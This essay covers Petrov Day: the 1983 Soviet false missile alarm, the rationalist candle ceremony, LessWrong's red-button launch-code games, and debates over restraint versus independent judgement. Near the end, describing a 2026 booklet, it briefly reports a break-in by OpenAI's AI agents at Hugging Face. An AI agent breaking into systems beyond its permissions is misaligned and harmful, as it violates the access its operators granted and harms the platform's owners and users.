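# Raemon's "Modes of Petrov Day" and the dispute over what Petrov Day means

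## The 1983 false alarm and the start of Petrov Day

Petrov Day is an informal holiday on 26 September. It commemorates Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Most people who observe it are rationalists or effective altruists, two communities that overlap. Rationalists gather around the online forum LessWrong and study how people reason and go wrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good. Many in both communities worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

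People who observe Petrov Day disagree about what it is for. "Modes of Petrov Day", a short LessWrong post by Raemon (the user name of Raymond Arnold), ranks ways of celebrating by difficulty and does not argue for one meaning over another. The rival readings come from its comments, later posts and a comment Raemon wrote in 2023. In these readings, Petrov stands for restraint, honest independent judgement, or the danger of relying on a faulty warning system. All of them rest on what happened in one bunker in 1983, and parts of that story are less certain than people usually make them sound.

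### The night of 26 September 1983

Relations between Moscow and Washington were already poor that year. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, Korducki (2025) points to President Ronald Reagan's "evil empire" speech in March and his announcement that month of a programme to build space weapons that could shoot down missiles. On 1 September, Soviet jets shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, including a US congressman. Shuster (2017) notes in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had a reputation for paranoia about an American strike on his missile silos.

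Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow that ran the Oko ("eye") warning satellites. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the equipment. Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor that could detect the heat of a burning rocket motor against the background of space, but not against the Earth's surface. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a wide-angle view as an auxiliary check, and the satellites sent all the data to the bunker in real time.

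Of Oko's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The Soviet military nonetheless put Oko on combat duty in 1982 with its software problems unsolved.

Petrov, who was 44, knew those problems from working on Oko. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race. He spent most of his time on Oko's software and took regular 12-hour shifts at the command centre to keep up with how the system ran.

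Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with a single word in red letters, translated in English accounts as "launch" or "start". A satellite had registered a missile leaving Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four more followed, and the display changed to warn of a missile attack. The computer rated the alert's reliability at the highest level. Petrov said in a BBC interview (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he sat for some seconds unable to move. His crew left their seats and looked at him.

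Petrov then telephoned headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. He did not know he had been right until 23 minutes later, when no warhead had landed.

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert, some better than others. He had always been told in briefings that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles from a single base made no sense as an attempt to cripple the Soviet Union. He also knew that Oko was new and unreliable. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that anything real could have passed them all so quickly.

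Later accounts often add another reason to doubt the alarm, which is that Soviet ground radar showed nothing. This was weak evidence when Petrov had to decide, because radar detects a missile only once it rises above the horizon, minutes after a satellite could have seen the launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) and The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision* both mention this delay. Radar would also have shown nothing in the opening minutes of a real attack, so the lack of detections became useful evidence only as time passed.

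Petrov never claimed to have been sure that the alarm was false. He put the odds at 50-50, and told Shuster that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Since he thought the odds were even, that reluctance must partly explain the decision that admirers credit to his reading of the evidence.

Investigators took six months to find the cause. The satellite Cosmos 1382 had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of high clouds, and the software had identified the glare as rocket plumes. Engineers rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

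### What Petrov told his superiors

Published accounts disagree about whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wrote in *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* that he "decided not to report this to his superiors". A 2017 obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, gives the same version. But in *The Man Who Saved the World*, also on NTI's website, Petrov "flagged the incident as a false alarm". Shuster and The Times of Israel also write that he told his commanders the system was wrong. The BBC printed both versions in one article, where Petrov decides not to report the launches near the top and later calls the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction.

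The second version is much better supported, because it is the one in Petrov's own detailed recollections. It also explains how the first could have arisen. Petrov did not report an *attack*, and a hurried writer can easily shorten that to "did not report". Complete silence would not have hidden the alarm from the Soviet General Staff, because Oko sent its alerts there automatically, according to Russia Matters. The generals needed the duty officer's opinion of the alarm.

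It is harder to settle whether Petrov broke the rules. The BBC called his decision a breach of instructions, and the EA Forum, the effective altruists' online forum, says in its entry on Petrov that he "defied Soviet military protocol". Petrov did say that the protocol required the decision to rest on the computer readouts, and he overrode them. But the same protocol left the decision to the duty officer and set no limit on how long he might think. Petrov had also written the operating procedure himself, and in a 2004 interview he described his crew running through all the checks it required. He departed from the instructions in the conclusion he drew from those checks. This matters to later disputes over which virtue, if any, the holiday should honour.

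### Did he save the world?

Petrov's job was to watch the data, judge it and report to his superiors. He could not launch missiles himself. His decision averted a war only if his superiors would have accepted a confirmed alarm as real and the leadership would then have fired before any American warhead landed.

Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had confirmed the alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees. He told Korducki that Petrov was several layers down a chain that ran through the air defence forces and the General Staff to the national command authority. False alarms were fairly common, and the officers at each level had established ways of checking them. Those officers would also have had a little more time than Petrov, and the radars would have continued to show nothing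 during that time.

The larger disagreement is about launch on warning, a policy of firing back when an attack is detected, before it lands. *Petrov Day* (2014), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, presents this as the official Soviet strategy and concludes that the human species nearly ended that night. Most popular accounts assume the same.

Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, explains why Western observers came to believe that launch on warning was the Soviet Union's primary option. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built an expensive warning network and put much of its effort into land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Such missiles are vulnerable in their silos, so they seemed useful only for striking first or for firing on warning. The inference was reasonable, but Podvig thinks the Soviet Union never treated launch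 on warning as its primary option.

Much of his evidence comes from what the network could not see. The radars left approaches from the north and north-west uncovered, and the satellites could not detect launches from submarines at sea. A state that meant to stake everything on a few minutes' warning would hardly have accepted such gaps. The network's main task was to detect a massive attack. Soviet commanders apparently believed that after anything smaller they would have enough weapons left to retaliate, and on that logic five missiles gave them little reason to hurry. They also expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, lasting hours or days, in which they could raise the alert level and protect their forces. (This last point is less comforting than the others, since someone in Moscow might well have seen September 1983 as just such a period.)

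Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." He said that if the leadership had taken the alarm seriously, it would first have issued a preliminary command, which only enabled the system to transmit a launch order. The launch order itself would have come only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Podvig's earlier article, *The operational status of the Russian space-based early warning system* (1994), called the capability to launch on warning an important building block of deterrence for both countries. A capability is not the same as a primary plan, so the article does not quite contradict his later statement, but his emphasis changed considerably as he studied how the Soviet system had come to be built.

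Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who campaigned for disarmament, held the opposite view. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as arguing that if Soviet leaders had been told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide, they would have chosen to retaliate.

Blair was predicting what frightened people would do, and Podvig was describing doctrine and equipment, so each could be right about his own subject. A leader who thinks his country has minutes left can ignore doctrine. But Blair's scenario assumes that the leaders have been told the attack is real, which would have required every headquarters above Serpukhov-15 to miss what Petrov noticed. Even if Petrov had missed it too, war that night would have required a series of further failures, and nobody can say how likely that was. The evidence supports the claim that Petrov removed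 one chance of catastrophe, probably a small one, but not the claim that he alone saved humanity.

Petrov's decision was still brave. The Soviet military was proud of having a computer make the assessment, and Podvig, the chief sceptic about the legend, told Korducki that it took "courage and guts" for an officer in so rigid a hierarchy to contradict the computer. Petrov could not have known that his superiors would probably catch the error, so as far as he could tell, his phone call mattered a great deal.

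### What happened to Petrov

By his own account, praise came first. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, congratulated him. Then came an investigation, and the questioners pressed him on why he had not written events down as they happened. (He answered that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.)

Petrov's later statements about how the army treated him differ in emphasis. In a 2004 interview he said he was not surprised that he received no reward, because if the army had honoured him, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault, probably the influential scientists who had designed the system. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had been reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision.

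Other sources describe harsher treatment. The US National Park Service, which hosted Petrov at a former Minuteman missile site in 2007, states in *Stanislav Petrov* that his superiors denied him promotions and reassigned him, and that he retired early. The Times of Israel adds that his commanding officer, evidently Votintsev, did not support him at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Petrov's memory of being congratulated. It seems safe to say that he received no official honour and was told off over paperwork, but it is much less clear whether the army ended his career over the incident.

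The incident stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the early 1990s. Petrov said he had kept quiet for ten years because he was ashamed that a Soviet system had failed in this way. He later received foreign awards, including the Dresden Prize in 2013, but tended to dismiss them. "Nonsense! I was just doing my job," he told Shuster in 2015. He died on 19 May 2017 in a small town outside Moscow. The news spread only that September, after a German friend wrote a blog post about it, according to AFP's report in The Daily Star, *'The man who saved the world' dies in Russia*.

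### From a blog post to a candlelight ceremony

The holiday began ten years before that obituary, on 26 September 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays became the core of LessWrong, published *9/26 is Petrov Day* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The post, a few hundred words long, told the story from Flight 007 to Petrov's small pension and asked readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world." Yudkowsky hoped that people who decide not to start nuclear wars would one day be as famous as Britney Spears. The post contained no ritual and very little interpretation.

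Yudkowsky stated that Soviet policy called for launch on warning, and that Petrov had acted solely on the belief that the United States would not attack with only five missiles. A commenter named Aaron pointed out that Petrov had also said that the radars had detected no missiles and that the satellite system was still immature.

Other commenters objected to the phrase "destroy the world". One of them, steven, asked whether it was meant literally. He wrote that nuclear war would have been unimaginably awful, but that destroying the world is different from destroying much of it, and that our descendants a million years from now, if there are any, would care a good deal about the difference. Anders Sandberg, who was reading the original research on nuclear winter at the time, thought that a full-scale war would probably not have ended humanity or civilisation, though it would have done terrible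 harm to both. Yudkowsky conceded the point ("Yes, fair enough"), but the phrase remained in use. It is doubtful that even the worst outcome of that night would have met the definition of an existential risk, unless civilisation had failed to recover.

Some readers wanted to help Petrov himself. The economist Robin Hanson asked how to get money to him, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom said he was sending a small donation. Carl Shulman thought Petrov's later life set a perverse example for anyone in a similar position, and suggested a prize for people who avert mega-disasters. Petrov received a similar prize, the Future of Life Award, in 2018, the year after his death.

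For several years, Petrov Day was mostly a day of remembrance. *Petrov Day Reminder*, a 2014 LessWrong post, also asked readers to consider whether their work raised the chance of the world's destruction, and to stop if it did. It pointed to a new ritual by James (Jim) Babcock.

Babcock had announced the ritual that month in *Petrov Day is September 26*. He wrote that it was meant to make catastrophic and existential risk "emotionally salient" by setting it in historical context, with examples of people handling it well and badly. It was for people who already knew about these risks and cared about preventing them, and he warned that it was not for the uninitiated. Secular Solstice's *Ritual Report*, a review of an early New York celebration, lists nuclear war, climate change, engineered plagues and artificial intelligence as the dangers participants had in mind. Citadel, a rationalist group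 house in the Boston area, had held a version in 2013, possibly without the full structure, a year before the usual founding date.

The ceremony suits five to ten people around a table and takes about an hour. In the full script, which LessWrong's *Petrov Day* reproduces, participants take turns reading aloud. Between readings they light candles for fire, language, agriculture, writing, science, industry and computers, each from an earlier one. They blow out the agriculture candle to mark the millennia in which people forgot as much as they learned, then relight it as writing. The science candle goes out for the Black Death, and after the printing press someone relights it by touching it to all the other flames in turn.

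During the ceremony, everyone writes down the name of the oldest relative they can identify, and later something surprising they learned in the past week. The papers are piled in the middle of the table and, in the script, represent history, knowledge and civilisation. When the story reaches 1983, the reader holds the candle of industry over the pile, close enough that a twitch would set it alight. Those present are asked what they would have done. They watch the flame and hold their breath until the reader exhales. Someone then reads out that Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

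Two more candles, one for a good future and one for a bad future, stand unlit at the end of the row. Near the end of the ceremony, someone holds the lit candle for computers beside both without lighting either. Six people then raise the lit candles and recite a blessing for each, and the group answers "I will remember". The script ends with the statement that the candles no longer symbolise anything.

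The ceremony relies heavily on factual readings, and its text has needed a fair amount of correction. Boston organisers found an inaccurate account of another Cold War incident and the wrong name for Petrov's Dresden Prize. The Austin Less Wrong Ritual Working Group's *Petrov Day Ceremony* (2023) shortened the script and added that Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm "despite not really knowing this was the case". The addition better reflects Petrov's uncertainty, since he put the odds at 50-50.

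Babcock deliberately made the ceremony hard to scale. Arnold, who contributed to the script and created the Secular Solstice, the rationalists' winter gathering, explained why in *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* (2025). The Solstice had begun in living rooms and grown into large productions that could feel more like a show than a holiday. Babcock modeled the Petrov Day ceremony on the Seder, the Passover meal at which a family retells a story around the table, and everyone has to sit within reach of the candles. People still hold it that way. The invitation to a Berkeley gathering, *Petrov Day Ceremony (TODAY)* (2024), opens with Yudkowsky's sentence about taking a minute and describes an hour of reading from Babcock's booklet. Arnold admitted as a drawback that few people ever hear of the ceremony. The holiday reached a much larger audience from 2019, when LessWrong's staff put a red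 button on the website.

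## Raemon's post and the case for practising restraint together

The red button began at parties, three years before LessWrong's staff put one on the website. Arnold (2016), in *Petrov Day: Discussion of The Button*, credited Andrew Rettek with suggesting a big red button and the user Vaniver with deciding what should happen when someone pressed it. Several groups tried it that year. If a party was on its own, pressing the button ended it. Two parties could also pair up, so that pressing the button at one ended the other after a two-minute countdown, during which the targeted party could retaliate.

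Arnold liked the pairs partly because Babcock's ceremony works only with a small group, and an overcrowded party could now split in two. He also expected the most fun part of the ritual to spread fastest. He could easily imagine Petrov Day becoming popular among people who didn't think concretely about existential risk.

### The five modes

Arnold's post, "Modes of Petrov Day", put these customs in order of difficulty, in the vocabulary of video games:

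- Easy Mode: people spend time together or share a meme. Nothing is at stake.
- Normal Mode: they hold a quiet, dignified ceremony. Again nothing is at stake.
- Hardcore Mode A: during the ceremony, the hosts unveil a large red button. If anybody presses it, the ceremony is over and everyone goes home without speaking. (There is no Mode B.)
- Hardestcore Mode: if anyone presses the button, the participants may never celebrate Petrov Day again.
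- Multiplayer Hardcore or Hardestcore Mode: a website connects two houses. If someone in one house presses the button, the other house receives a launch alarm and has 60 seconds to respond. When the time runs out, its party ends and the guests leave in silence. The website also has some chance of giving a false alarm.

"Modes of Petrov Day" is a very short post that sorts celebrations, mostly by how much one guest can spoil. It does not argue that Petrov Day is about restraint or anything else. Only Multiplayer Mode comes close to putting guests in Petrov's position, because those who hear the alarm have a minute to decide what to do and cannot tell whether the other house has really fired.

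Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and his colleagues had built a website for the multiplayer game in about two days. People in one house targeted another by typing in its name, and anyone who guessed the name could attack it. The target had 60 seconds to retaliate, which would destroy the attacker too but could not save the target. Someone asked whether the app would ever give a false alarm and was told "Maybe."

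LessWrong dates the post 17 September 2019, but it is at least a year older. A Boston organiser commented that they expected to celebrate on the actual anniversary, "this Wednesday", and 26 September fell on a Wednesday in 2018. Another commenter linked to a write-up of games held on 22 September that year. Arnold evidently revised the post in 2019, and the site shows the later date.

The Boston group was planning Normal Mode. It had rejected Hardcore Mode in earlier years, partly because some guests went to a lot of trouble to attend and a single button press would have sent them home.

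### Why would anyone press it?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz commented that he still did not see why anyone would push the button during a ceremony. Ben Pace, a member of LessWrong's staff, replied that the point was not that anyone sane would push it. He wrote that civilisation keeps building such buttons, giving nuclear weapons and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) as examples. He therefore thought it good practice for people to sit together where any one of them could destroy something they all value, and choose not to. Pace could think of no good reason to press the button and said he would be angry at anyone who did.

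One commenter would have preferred a game with some temptation in it, and proposed one in which each party starts out bound to destroy $10. Either party could save $1 of its own by adding $2 to the other's loss. Another commenter wanted the button to launch a bottle rocket or light a sparkler, which would be exciting enough to tempt people without rewarding them for hurting anyone.

The games of 22 September 2018 suggest another answer to Mowshowitz's question. Groups in Seattle and Oxford each had a cake, which they would lose if the other side attacked. One second after Seattle's countdown reached zero, someone there pressed the button as a joke, apparently thinking it no longer worked. Oxford's countdown was still running, so the attack counted, and the Oxford group burned its cake. Pace's argument concerns people who knowingly hold back, and practising that kind of restraint does little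 to prevent an attack caused by mismatched clocks.

### The button goes online

In 2019 LessWrong's staff put the button on the site's front page and sent launch codes to 125 users they trusted. Anyone could press the button, but only a valid code would take the front page down for 24 hours. Nobody entered one. Pace (2019), in *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019*, counted 102 logged-in users who pressed the button and 18 who also submitted codes. None of the 18 had received real codes. Two of them had copied fake codes that Paul Crowley, who held real ones, had posted on Facebook, and one of those two left off the last character.

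People found more reasons to press than Mowshowitz had expected. Jeff Kaufman, who had real codes, asked whether anyone would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation in return for a launch, and the discussion settled on $1,672. He dropped the idea after two other code-holders objected. An account named after Quirinus Quirrell, a character in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction, threatened to bring down the site at 9pm. Pace spent his candlelit ceremony glancing nervously at a laptop that reloaded the front page every 60 seconds.

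In 2020, the staff gave codes to 270 users, and one of them took the page down. The next year, LessWrong and the EA Forum each gave 100 of their own users codes that would take down the other site's front page. The attacked side would then have an hour to retaliate. One recipient deleted his code as an act of arms reduction, and others publicly promised to retaliate. Around midday, some visitors saw a "missile incoming" message with a frozen 60-minute timer. It vanished when they reloaded the page, and they could not tell whether it was a test or a bug. Neither site's front page was taken down that day.

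### The case for restraint

Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby and organised LessWrong's side of the 2021 event, gave the fullest defence of the button in *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021). Bloom argued that members of the community may soon face real choices like Petrov's, in AI, biology or public policy, so the values they adopt now matter. A person with launch codes might use them for fun, to protest against the ritual, or to collect a bribe. If everyone in a large group leaves the codes alone, each of them has put the group's trust ahead of those motives. Bloom wanted to be able to say truthfully that the community contained 1,000 such people.

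A commenter on Pace's follow-up doubted that this mattered much, since a tradition among LessWrong users cannot protect the world from everyone else. Another replied that some people in these communities already pursue projects despite others' warnings that they are dangerous. He also expected more members to reach positions of real power over the next decade, especially in AI, and thought practice would help them handle such decisions better. That seems to me the best reason to care about the button, though it assumes that the habit of restraint carries over from a web page to a laboratory or a ministry, which nobody has tested.

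Bloom also reconciled restraint with Petrov's willingness to trust himself by saying that people should use their own judgement to *avoid* destructive acts, but should not rely on it alone to *commit* them. The reason is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the act becomes more likely than the group's overall judgement warrants, because the most mistaken person decides. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who had both commented on Yudkowsky's original post, described the curse in a paper with the philosopher Thomas Douglas.

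The curse can arise even when everyone is well-meaning and intelligent. Suppose an act would do some harm, and each person's estimate of its value contains a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm). One person deciding alone would wrongly think the act worthwhile about 16% of the time. If any one of five equally careful people can go ahead, the chance that somebody does is 58%. With 20 such people, it is 97%. One remedy is for each person to ask why the others have held back, and to give their judgement some weight before acting.

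One commenter in 2019 thought the button had nothing to do with the unilateralist's curse. The curse concerns people who disagree about whether an act would do good, he argued, whereas pressing the button only did harm, so anyone who pressed it was a troll. He suggested creating a real dilemma by attaching a $10,000 donation to a launch and keeping the launcher anonymous. A reply pointed out that people had felt real temptation, and Kaufman's offer supports this. Kaufman thought bed nets might be worth more than a day of LessWrong's front page, but he deferred to other code-holders who disagreed, which is almost exactly the behaviour the ritual was meant to teach. The commenter was right about most code-holders, though, because nobody had offered them anything.

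### How much a quiet day proves

If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of pressing the button (entering a valid code), the chance that nobody presses it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance that each person presses | 125 people (2019) | 200 people (2021) | 270 people (2020) | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% | 82% | 76% | 37% |
| 1% | 28% | 13% | 7% | under 0.01% |

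A group in which everyone is 99% reliable will therefore usually fail. For Bloom's 1,000 people to have a 90% chance of getting through the day without anyone pressing the button, each could press it only about once in 9,500 such days. The restraint reading's strongest point is that a widely shared power becomes dangerous even when each person is only slightly untrustworthy, and the button makes that easy to feel.

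One day without a launch is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Someone who began by thinking the 0.1% and 1% figures equally likely should, after 2019, favour the lower one by about three to one. The 2021 result is weaker evidence than the table implies, because Bloom reported that only 70 of the EA Forum's 100 recipients and 30 of LessWrong's opened the email that day. (The true numbers may be a little higher, since such tracking can miss people who block images.) With only about 100 people holding back, that year alone favours the lower figure by roughly two and a half to one. The 2020 launch favours the higher figure by nearly four to one. Together, the three years favour the lower figure by only about two to one.

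These calculations also assume that people decided independently, but they argued in public, offered trades and talked each other out of them. In 2021, people had promised to retaliate, so one launch would have made a second much more likely.

A quiet day might also show only that the organisers were good at picking people. As one commenter told Bloom, even if half of all LessWrong users would press the button, it would still be possible to find 100 who would not. Some of the ritual's critics granted that picking well was an achievement in itself, and it is a useful one, because anyone who hands out dangerous power has to make the same kind of choice. But an ordinary member learns very little from it about whether to trust the next member they meet.

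### Consent and the fear of disgrace

The organisers sent codes to people who had not asked for them. Someone who disliked the ritual could either do nothing, which looked like support, or take down a website and face the consequences. The 2021 emails did not explain those consequences well to people who had missed the earlier years. One EA Forum recipient thought her email looked like an invitation to a murder mystery and joked about it on Twitter. People then warned her privately that she might lose job opportunities if she pressed the button.

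Bloom accepted most of this criticism. He apologised for the wording, said he would have been to blame if it had misled anyone into launching, and admitted that he had not reread the previous year's comments, which raised many of the same problems. He also conceded that the organisers had decided by themselves what counted as good and bad behaviour, and that they had more power over the community than they had realised. Aaron Gertler, who ran the EA Forum's side, called the objection about consent "unassailable", because refusing to play looked exactly like playing. By 2024 LessWrong had made participation opt-in, and more than 300 users joined (Arnold, 2024, *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*).

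Bloom still wanted to treat the day seriously, because he thought grave risks called for a grave ritual. He estimated that LessWrong was worth at least $2,700 a day. A commenter's estimate was about $300, since only the front page would go down and people could read the same articles a day later. If the commenter was right, it is hard to justify risking anyone's reputation over so small a loss.

Making the game opt-in solves the problem of consent, but participants can still be publicly disgraced for pressing the button. Pace (2020), in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, told all 270 recipients that their codes were personalised, "so that it will be clear who nuked the site". In 2019 he had said he would name anyone who succeeded. A participant in the EA Forum thread *How would you run the Petrov Day game* argued that people who hold back for fear of social consequences act out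 of self-interest, which undercuts the aim of building trust. Another critic said this fear made it extremely easy for him not to press, and he did not feel he had demonstrated anything.

Bloom answered that the ritual was meant to show that a group existed whose members could rely on one another when the stakes were high. That does not really meet the objection, because fear of disgrace would produce the same quiet day. A commenter on his retrospective offered a better defence, saying they were comfortable with the pressure because belonging to a community that enforces a norm makes it easier to stand by that norm in places that enforce the opposite one. Conscientious objectors, for example, have often come from religious communities.

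I think this justifies the ritual as training but not as a test. People absorb norms that others enforce, and a laboratory is still safer if its staff behave well partly to protect their reputations. But the dangerous cases include those in which a person expects never to be caught, and a ritual in which every code is tied to a name can't show how people would act then. Several people suggested anonymous codes. If nobody had pressed the button under that system, it would have been much better evidence of restraint, though that outcome would also have been much less likely.

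### Back to the candles

LessWrong had no button for Petrov Day in 2025. Arnold explained in *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony* that the previous year's game had been so elaborate that anything similar would have felt like a let-down, and people had complained for years that they could not tell whether they were playing a game or taking part in a sacred ritual. So he made an illustrated, animated version of Babcock's ceremony for the front page, which people without a local group could read by themselves. One reader went through it alone in a hotel room between working hours and called it the best Petrov Day project so far. An attempt to encourage meetups was less successful, partly because it clashed with other events.

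Some people still read the day as being about trust after the change. In *2025 Petrov day speech*, Lacombe (2025) told listeners that what he cherished most about the day was community, trust and responsibility for the ultimate consequences of our actions. His words closely follow a memo Pace had written four years earlier. The button also remained in use elsewhere. A teacher at an AI safety bootcamp split the participants into two teams that could destroy each other and added false alarms. One team attacked the other, which did not respond and was eliminated.

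As of 11 October 2026, LessWrong's index of Petrov Day posts had one entry for that year and no announcement of a website event. The index also leaves out the 2025 ceremony, so it may have missed an event in 2026 too. The entry is *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026), which the user laniakea posted on 1 September. It combines four earlier scripts, gives agriculture its own candle and drops the claim that the Black Death held back science. Laniakea wanted to use it with friends who are not interested in AI risk, and so removed most of the readings from AI papers. The new material covers OpenAI models' contributions to open mathematical problems, the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July, and the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia.

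## The case for independent judgement and honest reporting

Some critics would have disliked the button even with willing players and anonymous codes, because they thought it honoured the wrong quality. Petrov had gone against his computer and his instructions, but LessWrong commemorated him by asking people to do what everyone around them expected.

The user Lethriloth, in *All of Lethriloth's Comments + Replies*, made this case most sharply in 2021, in response to Bloom's retrospective. Lethriloth wrote that the ritual "misses what is admirable about Petrov by about a mile". Petrov was a sort of conscientious objector who defied social pressure and risked his career and his life, whereas the ritual showed that people in the community, under similar pressure, "fall in line and do what they are told." Another commenter objected to Bloom's hope of finding 1,000 people who would pass up the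 chance to be a troll or a conscientious objector, and thought that any reasoning that put conscientious objectors on that list had to be flawed. A third critic pointed out that if everybody opposed pressing a real button, nobody would have built it, so a game in which all the players disapprove of launching is poor preparation for a real crisis.

Bloom replied that the most important thing about Petrov was that he could have pressed a metaphorical button and didn't. He thought the pressure on Petrov made the choice more admirable, but the choice was the core of the story, and the ritual let people re-enact it. One reader objected that this was not unusual, because no leader of a nuclear-armed state had started a nuclear war either, not even Stalin or Mao. The reader thought Petrov was special because he made the right call under real uncertainty, with severe consequences for not passing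 the alert on. Bloom answered that the leaders who chose not to escalate the Cuban missile crisis deserved celebration too, and that the holiday didn't have to be only about Petrov.

The critics were right that almost every pressure in the ritual discouraged pressing the button, but their argument about Petrov was weaker. One of them wrote that Petrov's own subordinates were pressing him to report an attack, but according to the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, he shouted into an intercom for his crew to take their seats and get on with their work. The crew were evidently frightened, but that doesn't show they were demanding a particular report. Petrov also had a private incentive not to confirm the alarm, since a nuclear war might well have killed him.

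The pressure Petrov described most clearly came from the machine. "I would not trust the computer," he told the BBC. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, credits him with avoiding automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, and describes the case as the best-known near-accident of its kind. Doubting a computer that reports high confidence is a different skill from resisting pressure from friends, and the Petrov Day button didn't test either skill.

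Readers suggested ways to bring the game closer to Petrov's situation. LessWrong could pay $500 to the first person to launch and give $2,000 to a good cause if nobody did. Under another proposal, anyone who pressed would be offered $100, players would be in groups of four who all had to press, and 5% of the buttons would not respond to their owners. Lethriloth doubted that any ritual with many participants could celebrate ignoring social pressure, but thought this was no reason to build one that taught the opposite.

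### The "True Meaning of Petrov Day"

Arnold gave the fullest list of readings in a comment on Bloom's *Petrov Day Retrospective, 2023* (2023). He had chosen four virtues for a poll that year, and explained where they came from after years of argument over what he called the "True Meaning of Petrov Day":

- Not destroying the world. This was Yudkowsky's original theme, and the one the button stressed.
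- Resisting social pressure. Petrov did what he thought was right, so a crowd dutifully leaving a button alone for fear of disgrace is an odd tribute.
- Orienting quickly. Petrov noticed that he was in an unfamiliar situation, reconsidered what he knew, and worked out what he was trying to achieve.
- Accurately reporting what one believes. Arnold credited this point to Babcock, who had raised it only the week before. Petrov did not repeat what the machine indicated, but he did give his superiors his own view of it.

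Arnold left the dispute open, writing that the incident was not a film with an intended theme and that people could choose which lessons to take from it. He personally valued orienting, and admitted a year later that this put him in the minority on LessWrong's staff.

Petrov had to orient quickly. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes him as saying that he and his crew spent 15 seconds in shock, and puts his decision less than five minutes after the alert began. But much of what looks like quick thinking was preparation, because he had spent years on Oko's software and had written the operating procedure. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy remarked that if she had Petrov's job, she would train her fast judgement on such situations in advance.

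The same is true of his independence. An EA Forum writer observed in 2024 that Petrov would not have been so virtuous if he had been wrong, and suggested calling his quality "epistemic responsibility", which means recognising when one's own grounds for a belief are probably better than the other person's. Petrov knew about Oko's faults, so he had good reason to trust his own judgement over its warning. An officer who distrusted the computer out of stubbornness might have made the same telephone call, but leaving him in charge would have been dangerous.

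Pace offered another reading in the 2024 retrospective he wrote with Arnold. He saw the virtue of Petrov Day as taking ultimate responsibility for one's actions, including responsibility that nobody has asked one to take. He contrasted this with the excuse "I was just following orders". He argued that an organisation of people who take this responsibility would behave ethically, because each of them would inspect what they were about to do.

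Some of Petrov's own words support Pace. *The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024), the announcement of that year's game, quotes him as saying that he had imagined taking responsibility for unleashing a third world war and had decided that he would not. But he also insisted that he was only doing his job, and his job included judging alarms. He is a better example of taking an assigned responsibility seriously than of taking on an extra one. Pace also did not discuss the drawback that if everyone in a chain can stop an action on conscience, they will sometimes stop actions that should go ahead.

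### Was Petrov a unilateralist?

Several critics thought the button's lesson contradicted Petrov's story. Bloom's retrospective praised cooperation and warned against large unilateral actions. A commenter replied that Petrov had acted unilaterally and refused to cooperate with his peers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly describes his decision as disobedience in a system that favoured protocol.

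Arnold answered that Petrov was "quite unilateralist with respect to his role in the Soviet military", but not with respect to the world at large. Petrov departed from his instructions, but he imposed no catastrophe on anyone by doing so.

The distinction is useful, although Arnold probably exaggerated its first half. The protocol left the decision to the duty officer. Since the General Staff received the alert automatically, Petrov could only tell his superiors what he thought of it. They could still disagree, so the unilateralist's curse did not apply.

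Bloom's rule against committing destructive acts on one's own judgement alone leads to much the same verdict, since Petrov declined to confirm an attack. But the rule is hard to apply, because a person has to know which option is the destructive one. Had the missiles been real, a report of a malfunction would have left the Soviet leadership less time to protect its people and forces, and those people would not have thought of the report as inaction.

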